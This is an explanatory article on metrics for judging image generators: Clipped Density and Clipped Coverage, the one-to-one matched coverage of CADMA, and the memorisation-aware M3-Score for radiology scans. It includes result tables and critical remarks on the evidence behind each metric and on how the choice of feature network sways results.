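Salvy and colleagues keep the balls but limit how much any one image can affect the result. Suppose k = 2 and a generator produces three images, two of which lie in three real balls each and one in none. Their contributions to density are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so density is 1, a seemingly perfect score despite the bad image. Clipped Density limits each contribution to 1, which lowers the average to 0.67:

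contribution of a generated image = min( number of real balls it lies in / k, 1 )

Clipped Density = average contribution / the same average for real images

Clipped Density allows no ball to be larger than the median ball and caps the final score at 1. The size limit matters most for outliers. On CIFAR-10, the non-adversarial model RESFLOW had a density of 2.47 but a Clipped Density of 0.00. About 97% of the balls around real images contained none of RESFLOW's images, but four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs, including a toy ship on a stand and a horse with only two visible legs.

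The same correction changes the ranking of GANs on CIFAR-10. The last row of the table is a model related to diffusion.

| Generator | Density | Clipped Density |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 1.74 | 0.01 |
| BigGAN | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| PFGM++ | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Clipped Coverage starts from the number of generated images in each real ball:

raw score = average, over real images, of min( number of generated images in the ball / k, 1 )

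Even a perfect generator gets a raw score below 1, because by chance some balls contain fewer than k of its images. Salvy and colleagues derived the raw score to expect when a given share of a perfect generator's images is replaced with images outside every ball. They then convert each raw score back to the share of good images that would produce it on average, so the raw score expected from 80% good images becomes a Clipped Coverage of 0.8.

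This gives the values a meaning that density and coverage lack. A mixture of 40% real images and 60% noise would score 0.4. The best models reached only about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on FFHQ faces, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as considerable room for improvement, though such a score does not mean that 60% of a model's images look like noise. A progressively grown GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.06 for Clipped Density and 0.03 for Clipped Coverage, and Salvy and colleagues conclude that the model is not fit for medical use. The low scores justify caution, but the features come from DINOv2, a network for general images, and no radiologist judged the X-rays in this test.

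Clipped Coverage does not isolate diversity completely either. With StyleGAN's bedroom images, moderate truncation (ψ = 0.7) improved both scores because more generated images fell where real ones are common. Stronger truncation (ψ = 0.5) raised Clipped Density further but lowered Clipped Coverage, as expected from the trade-off. Both scores also correlated above 0.8 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, except on FFHQ, where Salvy and colleagues found no significant correlation. People judged single images, so the agreement is good evidence for Clipped Density but little evidence about whether Clipped Coverage measures diversity.

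### One-to-one matching

Ordinary coverage lets one generated image cover many real ones. *CADMA* prevents this by pairing images:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated images, N of each.
2. Draw a ball around each real image out to its k-th nearest real neighbour, usually with k = 70, but make no ball larger than the average one.
3. Link every generated image to each real image whose ball contains it.
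4. Form as many linked pairs as possible, using each image at most once.

The coverage score, called matched coverage here, is the number of pairs divided by N. Two further scores describe the images left over:

mode-dropping score = (real images with a generated image in their ball − pairs) / N

mode-collapse score = (generated images inside any real ball − pairs) / N

Suppose there are ten real 7s, six plain and four crossed, and each ball contains all 7s of the same kind and nothing else. The table shows five generators.

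| Generated images | Ordinary coverage | Matched coverage | Mode-dropping score | Mode-collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 plain, 4 crossed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 plain, 1 crossed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 plain, 1 crossed, 3 scrawls | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 copies of one plain 7, 4 copies of one crossed 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The names of the two extra scores are easy to misread. *CADMA* uses "mode dropping" only for kinds of image that the generator produces too rarely, so when crossed 7s disappear altogether, that score returns to 0 and matched coverage falls instead. "Mode collapse" means that the generator produces too many images of some kind, whether or not they differ from one another. Within-class mode collapse can therefore go undetected, as the last row shows, because each copy can pair with a different real image.

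### The test against a straight line

*CADMA* compares its score with eight others in four experiments, two with Gaussians and two with CIFAR-10 photographs. In one experiment, images of a single class gradually replace those of the other nine, and the correct score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.1. The table shows the average error of some of the measures across all four experiments.

| Measure | Mean error |
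|---|---|
| Matched coverage | 0.027 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.035 |
| Recall cover | 0.093 |
| Symmetric recall | 0.191 |
| Coverage | 0.209 |
| Recall | 0.213 |

The straight line assumes that diversity should reflect how often each kind of image appears. Recall ignores frequency, so it should stay high until nine of the ten classes vanish at the end. Its large error is therefore partly due to a different definition of diversity. Räisä and colleagues accept either definition in some of their experiments, as long as a measure follows it consistently.

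The gap between 0.027 and 0.035 is small, and the paper does not give error bars for all its experiments. Clipped Coverage was slightly more accurate in one of the four, where outliers replaced some of the Gaussian points. Clipped Coverage's good result is still useful evidence because it comes from the developers of a competing measure. Otherwise, most of the support for the new measures comes from their own developers, in tests they chose. But Salvy and colleagues did test theirs against the 30 criteria of Räisä and colleagues, and found a modest improvement. Clipped Density passed 19, compared with 17 for density in the same run, and Clipped Coverage passed 14, compared with 13 for coverage.

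Matched coverage also gives a mixed picture of real generators. The table shows results for 25,000 ImageNet images from each, with k = 20.

| Generator | Matched coverage | Mode-dropping score | Mode-collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.461 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.571 | 0.220 | 0.057 |
| GigaGAN | 0.549 | 0.244 | 0.044 |
| DiT-XL/2, standard guidance | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.042 |
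| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | 0.826 | 0.035 | 0.145 |

Of the three GANs, BigGAN has the lowest matched coverage and the highest mode-collapse score, which fits its low recall. But strong guidance raises the matched coverage of DiT-XL/2 even though it makes the model's images less varied. *CADMA* explains that guidance moves more generated images into the balls around real images, where they can form pairs. Only the mode-collapse score shows the loss of diversity, so a reader who looked at matched coverage alone would conclude that diversity had improved.

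The pairs can also help find specific faults. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the leftover images showed that the network produced too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds and no roosters.

### Memorisation and the choice of features

When the training images serve as the reference, a generator that copies them gets perfect matched coverage and a Chamfer-Fidelity of 0. Salvy and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not test for copying either. *M3-Score* therefore measures memorisation as well as fidelity and coverage, using the share of generated images that lie unusually close to a real one.

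The method is for radiology images and uses features from RadioDINO, a network trained on medical scans. It measures coverage in the fourth of the network's twelve blocks, memorisation in the ninth and fidelity in the last, on the theory that different faults appear at different depths. When the researchers progressively removed types of image from a set of brain scans, coverage fell in all twelve blocks, but recall rose in all twelve because the balls around the generated images grew.

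In the main test, scans from a diffusion model were close to real ones in fidelity but covered only 38% of them. (The abstract attributes these figures to a set of real scans, probably by mistake, since the introduction gives real scans a distance of 0.)

*M3-Score* also shows that results depend heavily on the feature network. With the same scoring rule, RadioDINO's features separated real from generated brain scans with an AUC of 0.819, compared with 0.555 for Inception's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But training on medical images does not guarantee better features. The paper cites a study by Woodland and colleagues in which rankings of medical image generators matched experts' rankings more closely when they used networks trained on ImageNet than when they used networks trained on the same scans as RadioDINO.

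Even rescaling one network's features can reverse a close result. When Vashist and colleagues scaled the DINOv2 vectors to length 1, one-step IMM had a better Chamfer-Fidelity than BigGAN (80.5 compared with 81.8, where lower is better). Without the scaling, BigGAN was slightly better (43.3 compared with 43.4).
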